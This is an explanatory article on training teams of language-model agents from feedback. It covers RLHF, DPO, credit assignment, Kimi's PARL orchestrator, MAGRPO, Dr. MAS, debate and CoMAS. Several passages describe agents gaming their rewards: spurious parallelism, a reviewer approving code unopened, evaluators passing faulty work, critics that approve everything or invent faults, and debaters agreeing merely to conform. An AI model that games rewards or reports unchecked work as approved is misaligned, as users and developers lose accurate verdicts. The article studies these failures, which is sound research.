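# How Teams of AI Agents Learn from Feedback, and How Human Feedback Can Align a Whole Team

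## What a team of agents can learn from

An AI agent is a language model that acts in steps. It uses tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, reads the results, and picks its next action. Several agents working on one task form a team, which researchers also call a multi-agent system. Many teams have an orchestrator, an agent that splits the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. Developers have built such teams to write software, plan chemistry experiments, steer groups of robots and discuss medical diagnoses.

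Agents can improve with feedback, which is information about how their actions turned out. Some feedback comes without human involvement, such as when a program crashes or one agent criticises another. The rest comes from people, and developers rely on it for alignment, which means making AI systems behave as people want. The standard methods for learning from people's judgments assume that one model produces one answer. But several agents contribute to a team's output, and the person judging it usually hasn't seen which agent did what.

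For example, a shopkeeper might ask a small team of software agents for a program to keep her accounts. A planner, which is also the orchestrator, turns the request into a specification. A coder writes the program, and a reviewer reads the code and tries the program out. The whole attempt, with its record of messages, actions and results, is called a run (or trajectory). If the coder runs a test and it fails, that is feedback from the environment. If the reviewer points out that the program accepts 31 February as a date, that is feedback from another agent. If the shopkeeper complains a week after delivery that she cannot export anything for her accountant, that is feedback from a person.

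An engineer at Anthropic described a real team organized in nearly this way in March 2026. Its planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification. A generator (the coder) built the product one feature at a time, and an evaluator clicked through the running application as a user would, then graded it on several criteria. Work that fell below the threshold on any criterion went back to the generator with a detailed critique. The engineer asked both a single agent and the team to build a tool for making retro video games. The single agent's games ignored the player's input, while the team's version worked but cost more than twenty times as much. This was only one comparison on one request, but the reason for having a separate evaluator applies more generally. Agents that grade their own work tend to praise it, and the engineer found it far easier to make a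 separate evaluator strict than to make the generator critical of itself.

Even so, the evaluator needed correcting. In early runs it found real faults, concluded they were minor, and approved the work anyway. Over several rounds, the engineer read the evaluator's logs, looked for places where the two disagreed, and rewrote its prompt.

### Where the feedback comes from

*Large Language Model based Multi-Agents* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) surveyed early systems of this kind and sorted their feedback by source: the environment, other agents, humans, or none. The last category covers simulations, for instance of how something spreads through a population, where researchers study the outcome and don't need the agents to improve. Human feedback was rare at the time. Only three of the about thirty systems in the survey's table received it: two teams of agents that developed software, and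 one that helped chemists optimise the synthesis of complex materials.

The classification is based on who delivers the feedback, so it can hide where the content came from. In Anthropic's team, the evaluator gave the generator critiques, which count as feedback from an agent. But the evaluator based them on what happened when it clicked through the application and on standards that the engineer had written into its prompt. Those standards reflected the engineer's taste in software, so part of the feedback came indirectly from a person.

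Guo and colleagues also pointed to a weakness in existing methods, which adjusted agents "in isolation" as each one stored its own experience or revised its own plans. Adjusting several agents jointly was still an unsolved problem in 2024. When agents learn separately, each can learn something and still leave the team worse off. In the accounts program, for example, the coder might learn to write dates in one format while the reviewer learns to reject that format.

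Work on the joint problem has grown quickly since then. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) gathers 51 works centred on teams of language models, nearly all from the eighteen months before May 2026. Earlier systems changed what agents remember or how they divide the work, without keeping the two consistent. *CoEvolve* (October 2026) addresses this mismatch, which is much like the one over dates, by updating patterns of collaboration together with the memories that support them.

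### What the feedback changes

When the coder reads a failed test and repairs the faulty line, the program gets better and the coder stays as it was. The next run starts from the same point. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*, draw the line here: an agent evolves only if experience leaves a lasting change in how it acts. They write a team as

$$\Pi = (\Gamma, \{\psi_i\}, \{C_i\}, \{W_i\})$$

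where $\Gamma$ is the structure that determines which agent acts when, $\psi_i$ is the language model behind agent $i$, $C_i$ is the text that the model works from (its prompt and its memory), and $W_i$ is its set of tools. Learning is then a rule $f$ that takes the current team, the record of a run $\tau_j$ and the feedback $r_j$, and returns a new team:

$$\Pi_{j+1} = f(\Pi_j, \tau_j, r_j)$$

Any part of $\Pi$ can change, including the tools and the structure, but most work on learning from feedback changes an agent's memory, its prompt or its model's weights.

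Memory is the easiest to change. An agent writes a note after one run, such as that a shopkeeper's accountant wants spreadsheets, and retrieves it in a later one. Most of the systems that Guo and colleagues surveyed worked this way. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced a commercial version called dreaming, a scheduled process that reviews past sessions for recurring mistakes and useful workflows, then rewrites the stored notes. It can pool lessons from several agents, and developers can choose to check the changes before they take effect. Harvey, which uses these agents for legal work, saw completion rates rise about sixfold in its own tests, which means the agents had been completing at most about 17% of the tasks. The notes included workarounds for particular file types and tools, and a few problems of this kind may have blocked many runs.

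A prompt is the standing instruction that an agent reads at the start of every run. Feedback can change it by a very simple rule, which *AMemGym* (2026), a test environment for assistants with long-term memory, states as

$$P_{k+1} = G(P_k, F_k)$$

Here $P_k$ is the current prompt, $F_k$ is the feedback, and $G$ is a language model that reads both and writes the next prompt. The Anthropic engineer who kept rewriting the evaluator's prompt did the same job by hand. The experiment compared a fixed prompt with prompts updated using either the test questions alone or the questions along with the agent's answers and the correct ones. Agents with feedback scored higher than agents with the fixed prompt. The prompt controlled how the agent wrote to its memory, and failures in reading from memory stayed about the same, so the feedback helped only with the part of the agent that the update could change.

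Weights are the numbers inside the language model, billions of them in a large one. Changing them requires training, which takes far more computation than editing a text file, and people can't read the resulting weights as they would a prompt. But training can instil behaviour that nobody knows how to put into instructions. Unlike a change to one agent's memory or prompt, a change to the weights can affect other agents. If the planner, coder and reviewer all run on the same model with different prompts, an update meant for the coder also changes the other two.

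### How preference labels train one model

The best-known way to use human judgments to update a model's weights is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference labels, each recording which of two outputs a person judged better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict these labels. Finally, they train the language model to increase the reward, which is the score the reward model gives its outputs.

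To get from "this one is better" to a number, the method needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, also adopt. For a prompt $x$ and two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ it reads:

$$P(\text{a person prefers } y_1) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are short for $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, the rewards of the two answers, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose the coder writes two versions of the export function, with rewards of 2.0 and 0.5. Since $e^{2.0} \approx 7.39$ and $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$, the model predicts that a person will prefer the first version with probability $7.39/(7.39+1.65) \approx 0.82$. Rewards of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same probability, because it depends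 only on the difference between the two rewards.

Nobody observes $r$ directly. Developers fit it by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ averaged over all the labels, where $y_w$ is the answer that the person preferred and $y_l$ the other. In the example the loss is 0.20 if the person did prefer the first version and 1.70 if she preferred the second, so confident mistakes are the most expensive. The last step then looks for a language model $\pi_\theta$ that maximises

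$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

The second term penalizes drift from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model that training started from, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates people's judgment, and is reliable only for outputs similar to those people have labelled. Without the penalty, training tends to find outputs that score well but that people would not like. Scoring well in a way the designers did not intend is called reward hacking.

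Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution of the problem above. For any reward, the best language model is

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. This looks useless at first, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer and nobody can afford to estimate it. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains nothing but the language model, its starting point and the labels. Write $\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y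 \mid x)$ for the factor by which training has changed the probability of an answer. The loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

Training on this loss makes preferred answers more likely than they were at the start, and the others less likely. If it has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the other, with $\beta = 0.1$, the expression inside $\sigma$ is $0.1 \times (\log 2 - \log \tfrac{1}{2}) \approx 0.14$. This implies a preference probability of 53%, up only slightly from 50% at the start. To reach the 82% of the earlier example, the ratio of the two answers' probabilities would have to grow by a factor of about three million. Small changes to each token can produce a shift this large, because the probability of a long answer is the product of hundreds of token probabilities.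 Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly get the most weight in each update. When Rafailov and colleagues left this weighting out, the model could degenerate.

In their experiments, with models of up to six billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising and answering in dialogue. According to Lambert, it caught on only some months later, after developers found that it needed a lower learning rate. He now treats RLHF and its relatives as one stage of training among several. Another is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the reward comes from an automatic check. For the accounts program, a failed test can be used to update the coder's weights without a reward model, while training on the shopkeeper's complaint requires preference labels or something like them.

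### One complaint, three agents

RLHF and DPO both attach a label to a whole answer, so if one sentence is bad and twenty are good, the label does not show which is the bad one. With a single model, this is a minor problem that more data can fix, because there is only one set of weights to change and, over many labels, bad sentences appear more often in the rejected answers.

Suppose the shopkeeper compares accounts programs from two different runs and prefers the one that can export. Her choice is a team-level preference, which is a preference label on the joint result. In the losing run, the planner left the export function out of the specification, the coder built exactly what the specification asked for, and the reviewer checked the program against the specification and passed it. The function would also be missing if the planner had asked for it, the coder had skipped it and the reviewer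 had failed to notice. The shopkeeper would have made the same choice in the same words. In the first case the planner should change, and perhaps the reviewer, but in the second the planner did its job. The user judges the product, but training has to change particular agents, so it needs a way to work out how much each agent, or each action, contributed to the result. This problem is called credit assignment.

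The simplest approach is to give every agent the team's reward. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) illustrates the problem with a pair of agents, one that proposes the reasoning and one that writes the final answer. Both receive the same learning signal even when one of them contributes little or does harm. Getting the full reward for contributing little is called free-riding. The opposite error, penalizing an agent for good work, is at least as bad. In the first story above, a shared penalty trains the coder away from following the specification, which was the one thing it did right.

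Over enough runs, the errors in a shared reward average out, and each agent's reward does track its own behaviour. Planners that forget features will lose more comparisons than planners that remember them, whatever the coder does. But this may take many runs. Zhang argues that the signal for any single decision gets harder to tell from noise as a run grows longer, because one final reward has to cover more decisions. He gives no proof or estimate of how fast the signal weakens, but his argument fits the reports he cites of unstable training when single-agent methods were applied to teams without modification. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, adds that a single agent already has to divide credit over time, and a team has to divide it across agents as well. Developers can do more runs when the reward comes from an automatic test. When it comes from a shopkeeper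 who must use two accounts programs before she can compare them, the number of available shopkeepers limits the number of runs.

For some decisions, even a large number of ordinary runs may not help. Suppose the orchestrator always calls in a reviewer once the code passes a certain length. Then there are no runs where it continued without one past that point, so we can't tell from the records how much the reviewer helped. Zhang notes that one needs runs with and without the reviewer from comparable starting points, or strong assumptions about what would have happened.

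*LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade-off between how easy feedback is to give and how informative it is. A single verdict on a whole output is easy to collect but a poor guide to what went wrong, while comments on particular passages or blocks of code are more informative but take more effort. People can also correct the output themselves, give instructions in advance, or let the agents infer their wishes from how they act. All of this helps, but a comment on one part of the product is still not a comment on one agent, and when an export function is missing, the shopkeeper has no place in the code to point to.

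Some products let the user choose which agent to give feedback to. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* documents an experimental feature in which a lead agent assigns tasks and combines the results, its teammates message one another, and the user can open any teammate's session and write to it directly. This leaves credit assignment to the user, which works for a programmer who has followed the work, but the shopkeeper would not know which agent to write to. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to train a chain of models directly on team-level preferences, or to calculate each agent's share of the credit.

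### Many people, or many agents

The question of what to do when people disagree about how one model should behave sounds similar and has a much larger literature. Zou and colleagues list the possible arrangements as one person with one agent, one person with several agents, several people with one agent, and several people with several agents. The shopkeeper and her software team are one person with several agents, so the difficulty is working out whose behaviour the label is about. When several people share one agent, everyone knows which model to train but has to decide whose judgment to follow.

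*Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how pooling people's preferences can go wrong. Half of a population values three options A, B and C at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half values them at 0, ½ and 1. If developers pool everyone's preference labels, each pair of options comes out exactly even, so a reward model has no basis for choosing among them. It may favor A or C by chance, and either one is worth 0 to half of the population. If the developers record which group each label came from, they can estimate the two sets of values separately and then apply a rule such as "make the worst-off group as well off as possible", which selects B.

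Any rule for combining people's preferences can be disputed. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies a theorem of the economist Kenneth Arrow to RLHF. The theorem shows that with three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions unless it lets one person decide everything. Mishra concludes that no single voting rule can settle what a model should learn, and that developers should disclose the rule they use. Arrow's theorem covers only rankings, so it does not strictly apply to the method of Zhong and colleagues, which estimates how much each group values each option. They still have to choose how to weigh one group against another, and they say openly that this is a value judgment that cannot be settled by statistics.

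The two problems occur together when several people judge the work of a team. If one customer of the accounts program wants exports and another wants fewer buttons, a pooled label on the finished product doesn't show who wanted what or which agent was responsible. The first problem is much easier to fix, because developers can record who gave each label when they collect it, and Zhong and colleagues assume they have. The responsible agent isn't recorded with the label, so someone has to work it out from the run.

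## Learning from task results: Kimi's Agent Swarm

The simplest way for an agent to learn from a failed run is to write down what went wrong and read the note before trying again. Shinn, Cassano and colleagues built such an agent in *Reflexion* (2023). After a failure, the language model wrote a short reflection on the cause, which stayed in its context for the next attempt at the same task. This required no change to the model's weights. The agent solved 91% of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, compared with 80% for GPT-4 without reflections.

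Later agents keep notes across many tasks, and these notes have to be maintained. In *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), Qizheng Zhang, Changran Hu and colleagues found that a model asked to rewrite its whole file of lessons could condense it to almost nothing. In one case, a single rewrite cut the file from 18,282 tokens (word fragments) to 122, and accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored with no notes. Their own system adds and edits separate entries instead, and on agent tasks it beat strong alternatives by an average of 10.6%. It could learn from results alone, such as whether a program ran, without being given the right answers.

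Notes work well for lessons that fit in a sentence, but the skill of dividing a job among dozens of helpers is harder to write down. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, trained this skill into its model's weights.

### Training only the orchestrator

The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes Moonshot's method, Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL). At each stage of a run, the orchestrator either uses a tool itself or creates a group of sub-agents and gives each one a subtask. The sub-agents work at the same time. Each has its own context (the text the model can see) and returns only the relevant results. The number of sub-agents and their roles are not fixed in advance.

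In his survey of reinforcement learning for teams of agents, Zhang divides an orchestrator's job into five decisions: when to create a sub-agent, whom to give the work to, how the agents communicate, how to combine their results, and when to stop. He considers Kimi the clearest public example of an orchestrator trained to coordinate. OpenAI and Anthropic have described how their teams of coding agents run, but not whether they train the coordination. Zhang found no explicit method for training the decision to stop in the work he surveyed.

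In PARL, only the orchestrator learns. The sub-agents run on earlier saved versions of the model, and Moonshot froze their weights. It did this mainly because the final answer doesn't show which sub-agents worked well, a problem called credit assignment. With frozen sub-agents, the orchestrator treats their reports much like a web page or the output of a program. Moonshot also wanted to avoid unstable training, which is a risk when all the agents keep changing and adapting to each other. To save computation, it started with small sub-agents and later switched to larger ones.

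This only partly solves the problem. The orchestrator still loses reward when a sub-agent misreads a page, and it still receives a single number for all of its own decisions. The sub-agents also learn nothing from working in the team.

The reward has three terms:

$$r = r_{\text{perf}} + \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}}$$

Here $r_{\text{perf}}$ scores the final result, $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents, and $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards it for the share of subtasks the sub-agents complete. Moonshot added $r_{\text{parallel}}$ because orchestrators trained without it tend to fall into "serial collapse", where they do all the work themselves. This is probably because an untrained orchestrator splits tasks badly, so its early attempts at delegation score worse than working alone, and it stops delegating before it learns to do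 it well.

But the orchestrator can collect a reward for creating sub-agents by creating dozens of them without dividing the task in any meaningful way. Moonshot calls this spurious parallelism and classes it as reward hacking. The completion term is meant to prevent it, since sub-agents with impossible or meaningless assignments tend not to finish them. It seems possible to game this term too, by assigning subtasks so trivial that sub-agents always finish them.

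Moonshot therefore reduces both $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero during training. Suppose one agent can answer a question with a single search, and the two extra terms together add 0.2 whenever the orchestrator uses helpers. The orchestrator earns 1.0 by working alone and 1.2 by using ten pointless helpers, so training favours using helpers. Once the extra terms are gone, both choices earn 1.0. On a harder question, where helpers raise the chance of success from 50% to 70%, $r_{\text{perf}}$ alone still rewards the orchestrator for using them. The extra terms are needed only until the orchestrator splits tasks well enough for helpers to improve its results.

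Moonshot also limits the length of a run, and the way it counts steps favours useful delegation:

$$\text{CriticalSteps} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(S^{(t)}_{\text{main}} + \max_i S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i}\Big)$$

In stage $t$, the orchestrator takes $S_{\text{main}}$ steps, usually one, and sub-agent $i$ takes $S_{\text{sub},i}$. The stage's total is the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent. If the orchestrator takes one step to launch three sub-agents that need 10, 12 and 40 steps, the stage counts as 41 steps. Splitting the longest subtask into two halves of 20 steps reduces the total to 21. Adding another twenty sub-agents with five steps each leaves it at 21, so the formula does not penalize unnecessary sub-agents. It measures how long the user waits, and the amount of computation can grow a great deal without affecting it.

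The training tasks also encouraged the orchestrator to delegate. Moonshot chose tasks that a single agent could hardly finish within its limits, such as searching many independent sources, reading very long documents or downloading files in bulk. The prompts did not tell the orchestrator to work in parallel. During training, accuracy and parallelism rose together.

### How much the swarm gained

On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, Kimi K2.5 scored 60.6% as a single agent and 78.4% as a swarm. On WideSearch, which requires gathering information from many sources, the swarm raised the score from 72.7% to 79.0%. It also reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster than the single agent, with the largest time savings at the highest target scores. On Moonshot's own test, the swarm raised the score from 41.6% to 58.3%, but Moonshot had designed those tasks to reward parallel work.

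The gain of 17.8 points on BrowseComp overstates the value of teamwork. Long searches fill up a single agent's context, and the agent that scored 60.6% couldn't clear it. When Moonshot let the single agent discard its history, its score rose to 74.9%, only 3.5 points below the swarm's. Moonshot presents the swarm partly as a way of managing context, because each sub-agent reads its own pages and the orchestrator sees only the conclusions. These comparisons also compare a trained swarm with a single agent, so they don't separate the benefit of training the orchestrator from the benefit of having sub-agents.

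According to Moonshot AI's model announcement, *Kimi K2.5*, the first version could run up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 tool calls in one task. The next version raised the limits to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps. In one example in *Kimi K2.6*, the orchestrator created 100 sub-agents to match a user's CV with 100 jobs in California and produced a customised CV for each job. This is close to an ideal case for a swarm because no application depends on any other.

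The K2.6 swarm scored 86.3% on BrowseComp, up from 78.4%. The single agent, again with its history discarded when necessary, improved from 74.9% to 83.2%. The swarm's lead shrank from 3.5 points to 3.1, so most of the swarm's improvement probably came from a better underlying model. The K2.6 announcement describes no change to how Moonshot trains the orchestrator.

The method doesn't seem to have changed much with Kimi K3, released in July 2026. The help page for its swarm mode, Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm*, still names PARL and gives the same limits of 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps. But a single agent's context now holds a million tokens. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the model scored 90.4% on BrowseComp with this larger context and no method for clearing it, which is higher than the K2.6 swarm's score. K3 is also a much larger model than K2.5, so we can't attribute the result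 to the context alone. Still, if swarms did well on this test partly because they had more context to work with, they should lose some of their advantage as single agents' contexts grow, though their advantage in speed should last longer.

### One reward for every agent

To improve the sub-agents as well, developers have to decide what signal each one learns from. One option is to score their outputs separately. *EPO* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2024) trained two models to do household tasks in a simulator. One chose subgoals, such as picking up an apple, and the other chose the movements to reach them. A reward model scored each one's output using what the agent saw and whether its actions had worked, so neither model was penalized for the other's mistakes. The researchers then turned these scores into preference pairs for training with a variant of DPO. But fitting the reward model required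 examples labeled with the correct subgoals and movements, which aren't available for most team tasks.

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, training every agent on one shared reward. They argue that individual rewards need careful design for each role and can make the agents work against one another, while a joint reward lets them specialise in whatever way improves the result. Their algorithm, MAGRPO, extends group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for training a single model on results.

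The update follows from how the agents act. Suppose agent $i$ writes a response $a_i$ after seeing the text $h_i$, and the team then receives a total reward, or return, $R$. The agents write their responses separately, so the probability of the joint response is the product of the individual probabilities, and its logarithm is a sum:

$$\log \pi(a_1,\dots,a_n \mid h_1,\dots,h_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \pi_{\theta_i}(a_i \mid h_i)$$

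A standard result in reinforcement learning, the policy gradient, gives the change in the weights that increases the expected return fastest. Only one term of the sum depends on agent $i$'s weights $\theta_i$, which leaves

$$\nabla_{\theta_i}\mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\big[R\;\nabla_{\theta_i}\log \pi_{\theta_i}(a_i \mid h_i)\big]$$

So each agent adjusts the probability of its own response, but in proportion to the whole team's return.

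Estimates of this average from a few runs are very noisy. Subtracting a constant from $R$ reduces the noise and leaves the average unchanged, because probabilities always add up to one and the gradient of the logarithm therefore averages to zero. MAGRPO has the team attempt the same task $G$ times and subtracts the group's mean return:

$$\hat{A}^{(g)} = R^{(g)} - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R^{(j)}$$

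This number is the advantage of run $g$. Training makes each agent's response in that run more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The mean includes run $g$ itself, which shrinks the expected update by a factor of $(G-1)/G$ but doesn't change its direction. In tasks with several turns, $R$ counts the rewards from the current turn onward. Moonshot also subtracts a group mean when it trains the orchestrator, but applies the result only to that agent.

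Suppose the team that writes the shopkeeper's accounts program makes four runs, which score 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.5, so the advantages are +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. In one of the successful runs, the reviewer approved the program without opening it. The reviewer receives +0.5, the same as the coder who wrote the working program, and becomes more likely to approve programs unopened. In one of the failed runs, the reviewer found the fault and the coder ignored it, but the reviewer still receives −0.5.

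More runs correct this kind of free-riding only if the reviewer's work affects the result. If the team succeeds in 60% of runs with a proper review and 50% without one, proper reviews earn more on average, but it takes about 200 runs of each kind to distinguish that difference from chance with reasonable confidence. If the coder is so good that reviews never matter, an idle reviewer earns the same as a careful one, so the shared reward doesn't favor careful reviews. This may not matter during training, but it leaves the shopkeeper with a useless reviewer when the coder does make a mistake. Some methods try to avoid this problem by giving each agent its own score, for instance with Shapley values from game theory.

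Liu and colleagues tested MAGRPO on writing and coding. In one writing task, two small models summarised the same Reddit post, one briefly and one in detail, without access to each other's text. The reward combined the summaries' lengths, vocabulary overlap and use of transition words. After training, the pair scored 94.5% on this reward, compared with 23.2% for an untrained pair working in the same way and 36.7% for a single model. The trained pair took 2.1 seconds, while the single model took 6.6 seconds.

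In the other writing task, two agents wrote parts of a paper's introduction from its abstract. Training raised their score from 59.6% to 93.1%. An untrained pair scored 87.7% when the second agent could read what the first had written, but took twice as long.

In the Reddit task, most of the improvement came from getting the lengths right. The structure score rose from 25.9% to 98.7%, while style similarity was already about 98% before training. Two agents can evidently learn to coordinate on a simple target without exchanging messages. But free-riding was hardly possible here, because each agent wrote half of the product and an empty summary would have ruined the length ratio. In a programming task, it is much harder to detect a reviewer that adds nothing to the finished program.

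### Longer runs and unstable training

Liu and colleagues describe their results as evidence for short tasks. A rough calculation shows how quickly the signal for each decision weakens as runs get longer. Suppose $T$ decisions contribute equally and independently to the result. Each then accounts for $1/T$ of the variance in the reward, and the rest is noise when judging that decision. The decision's effect is about $1/\sqrt{T}$ of the noise, so the number of runs needed to detect it grows in proportion to $T$. At 4,000 steps, the limit for Kimi K2.6, detecting it would take a thousand times as many runs as at four steps, and each run would take about a thousand times as much work.

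Learning is usually easier in real runs than this, because a few decisions often matter far more than the others, and an agent that makes the same kind of decision fifty times in one run gets fifty chances to learn from it. But the trend still holds, and it helps explain why Moonshot chose to train only one agent in such long runs.

*Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) showed that shared rewards can also make training unstable for teams trained with GRPO. GRPO usually subtracts the group's mean reward $\mu$ from each reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$, which keeps updates to a similar size when there is a single agent. But a team calls some agents more often than others, and for different kinds of problem, so the team's mean can be a poor baseline for a particular agent.

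For example, suppose the accounts team gains a debugger, which the orchestrator calls only when the program fails its tests. Nine of ten runs succeed, so $\mu = 0.9$ and $\sigma = 0.3$. The debugger acted once in each of two runs, and it fixed the program in one but not in the other. It receives $(1-0.9)/0.3 \approx +0.33$ for the success and $(0-0.9)/0.3 = -3$ for the failure. The failure counts nine times as much as the success, even though the debugger saved half of the runs in which it was called.

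Feng and colleagues proved that the average squared size of agent $k$'s update grows with the factor

$$\frac{\sigma_k^2 + (\mu_k - \mu)^2}{\sigma^2}$$

where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of the reward over the steps in which that agent acted. There is also a correction term, which they found to be much smaller in practice. For the debugger, the factor is $(0.25 + 0.16)/0.09 \approx 4.6$. It gets worse as the team improves. If 99 of 100 runs succeed and the debugger again rescues one of its two, the factor is about 50. Sudden large updates of this kind can destabilise the training of the whole team.

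Feng and colleagues address this by scoring each agent against its own mean and standard deviation, $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$, instead of $\mu$ and $\sigma$. The debugger then receives +1 for the rescue and −1 for the failure, and the factor is 1. They tested the method on a team of two agents that solved mathematics problems and a team of three that searched for information. Averaged over sixteen attempts per question, accuracy was 5.6% higher than with ordinary GRPO in mathematics and 15.2% higher in search, and the spikes in update size largely disappeared. The method also worked when agents ran on different models, with smaller models making the lower-level decisions.

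An agent is no longer penalized for being called only into difficult cases, but it still receives credit for the whole team's result. Suppose the planner, coder and reviewer each act once in every run of the earlier four-run example. Each agent's own average then equals the team's, so the remedy changes nothing. The reviewer that approved the program without opening it still gets as much credit as the coder that wrote it.

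## Learning from other agents: rewards from discussion, and the spread of cheating

Criticism from another agent is available even when no automatic test exists, and it costs far less than feedback from a customer. The simplest way to use it is multi-agent debate, which doesn't change the models' weights. Several copies of a language model answer the same question separately, then each reads the others' answers and writes a new one. This can repeat for several rounds.

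*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested debate among three copies of ChatGPT over two rounds. On arithmetic problems, a single agent got 67.0% right, a majority vote among three agents got 69.0%, and debate got 81.8%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the scores were 77%, 81% and 85%, respectively. In some cases every agent started with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one, which a vote can't do.

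Du and colleagues also noticed that the agents were rather "agreeable". Prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better answers. So at least some of the time, the agents probably changed their answers just to agree, without correcting a mistake.

### Debate against a simple vote

Later comparisons were less favourable to debate. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested teams of five agents on seven benchmarks. With a small Qwen model, a single agent averaged 72.1%, the best form of debate 73.8%, and a plain vote on the agents' first answers 76.9%. With a small Llama model, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. Adding rounds of debate usually lowered the score.

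Choi and colleagues explain this with a simple model of how agents update. Suppose an agent's belief consists of $A$ imaginary votes, of which a share $p$ are for the correct answer. It reads $n$ answers from its peers and adds each one as another vote. The peers run on the same model, so on average a share $p$ of their answers are correct too. The agent's expected belief after the round is then

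$$\mathbb{E}[p'] = \frac{pA + pn}{A + n} = p$$

An agent starts with 6 of 10 votes on the right answer and reads five more answers. On average, three of those are right, which brings it to 9 of 15, still 60%. Luck can raise or lower this share in a single debate, but the average across debates stays the same, so the process is a martingale. A vote does better because it combines separate attempts. If five agents are each right 60% of the time on a question with two possible answers, and their errors are independent, the majority is right 68% of the time.

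The model assumes that agents count answers and ignore the reasons given for them, so it doesn't cover an agent that spots a peer's arithmetic slip. It describes the value of debate when agents only go along with one another. The benchmark scores suggest that many real debates are close to this case.

### Turning a discussion into a reward: CoMAS

Debate at best improves an answer without changing the agents. *CoMAS* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used the discussion itself to train the agents' weights, without an answer key, automatic tests or human labels. Few others have tried this. Of the 84 works Zhang catalogued, he tagged only four as using rewards from debate.

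For each question, CoMAS picks an agent at random to propose a solution. It then picks an agent to criticise the solution, with instructions to point out every possible error. A third pick reads both texts and gives a score $\tau$ of 1, 2 or 3. A 3 means that the solution is correct and the criticism fails, a 2 that the critic found only minor flaws, and a 1 that the critic found a fatal mistake. The next proposer sees the recent solutions and criticisms but not the scores. The score sets two rewards:

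$$r_{\text{solution}} = \frac{\tau - 1}{2}, \qquad r_{\text{critic}} = \frac{3 - \tau}{2}$$

The proposer's and critic's rewards always add up to one, so whatever one gains, the other loses. The scorer gets no reward for its verdict and loses a point only if the system can't read the format of its score, so its reward doesn't favor high or low scores. Each agent plays all three roles over time and updates its own copy of the weights on everything it did.

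In one example, the proposer had to find the length of a copper wire and wrote its radius as 0.125 centimetres instead of 0.125 millimetres. The critic caught this error, but it also objected to the calculated volume of the wire and then offered the same figure as a correction. The reward encourages unfounded objections like this too, because a critic that correctly finds no errors earns zero. If the shopkeeper's coder writes a good accounts program, the reviewer can earn a reward only by convincing the scorer of a fault that doesn't exist.

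Xue and colleagues first removed the scorer and rewarded critics for agreeing with one another. The critics learned to approve every solution, and rewards climbed toward the maximum. When the team instead removed the critic and had agents score solutions directly, the agents grew stricter and rewards fell. In both tests, the agents performed slightly worse after training than before. With all three roles, rewards stayed near 0.5 and the four agents improved on all seven benchmarks, in each of four ways of using them.

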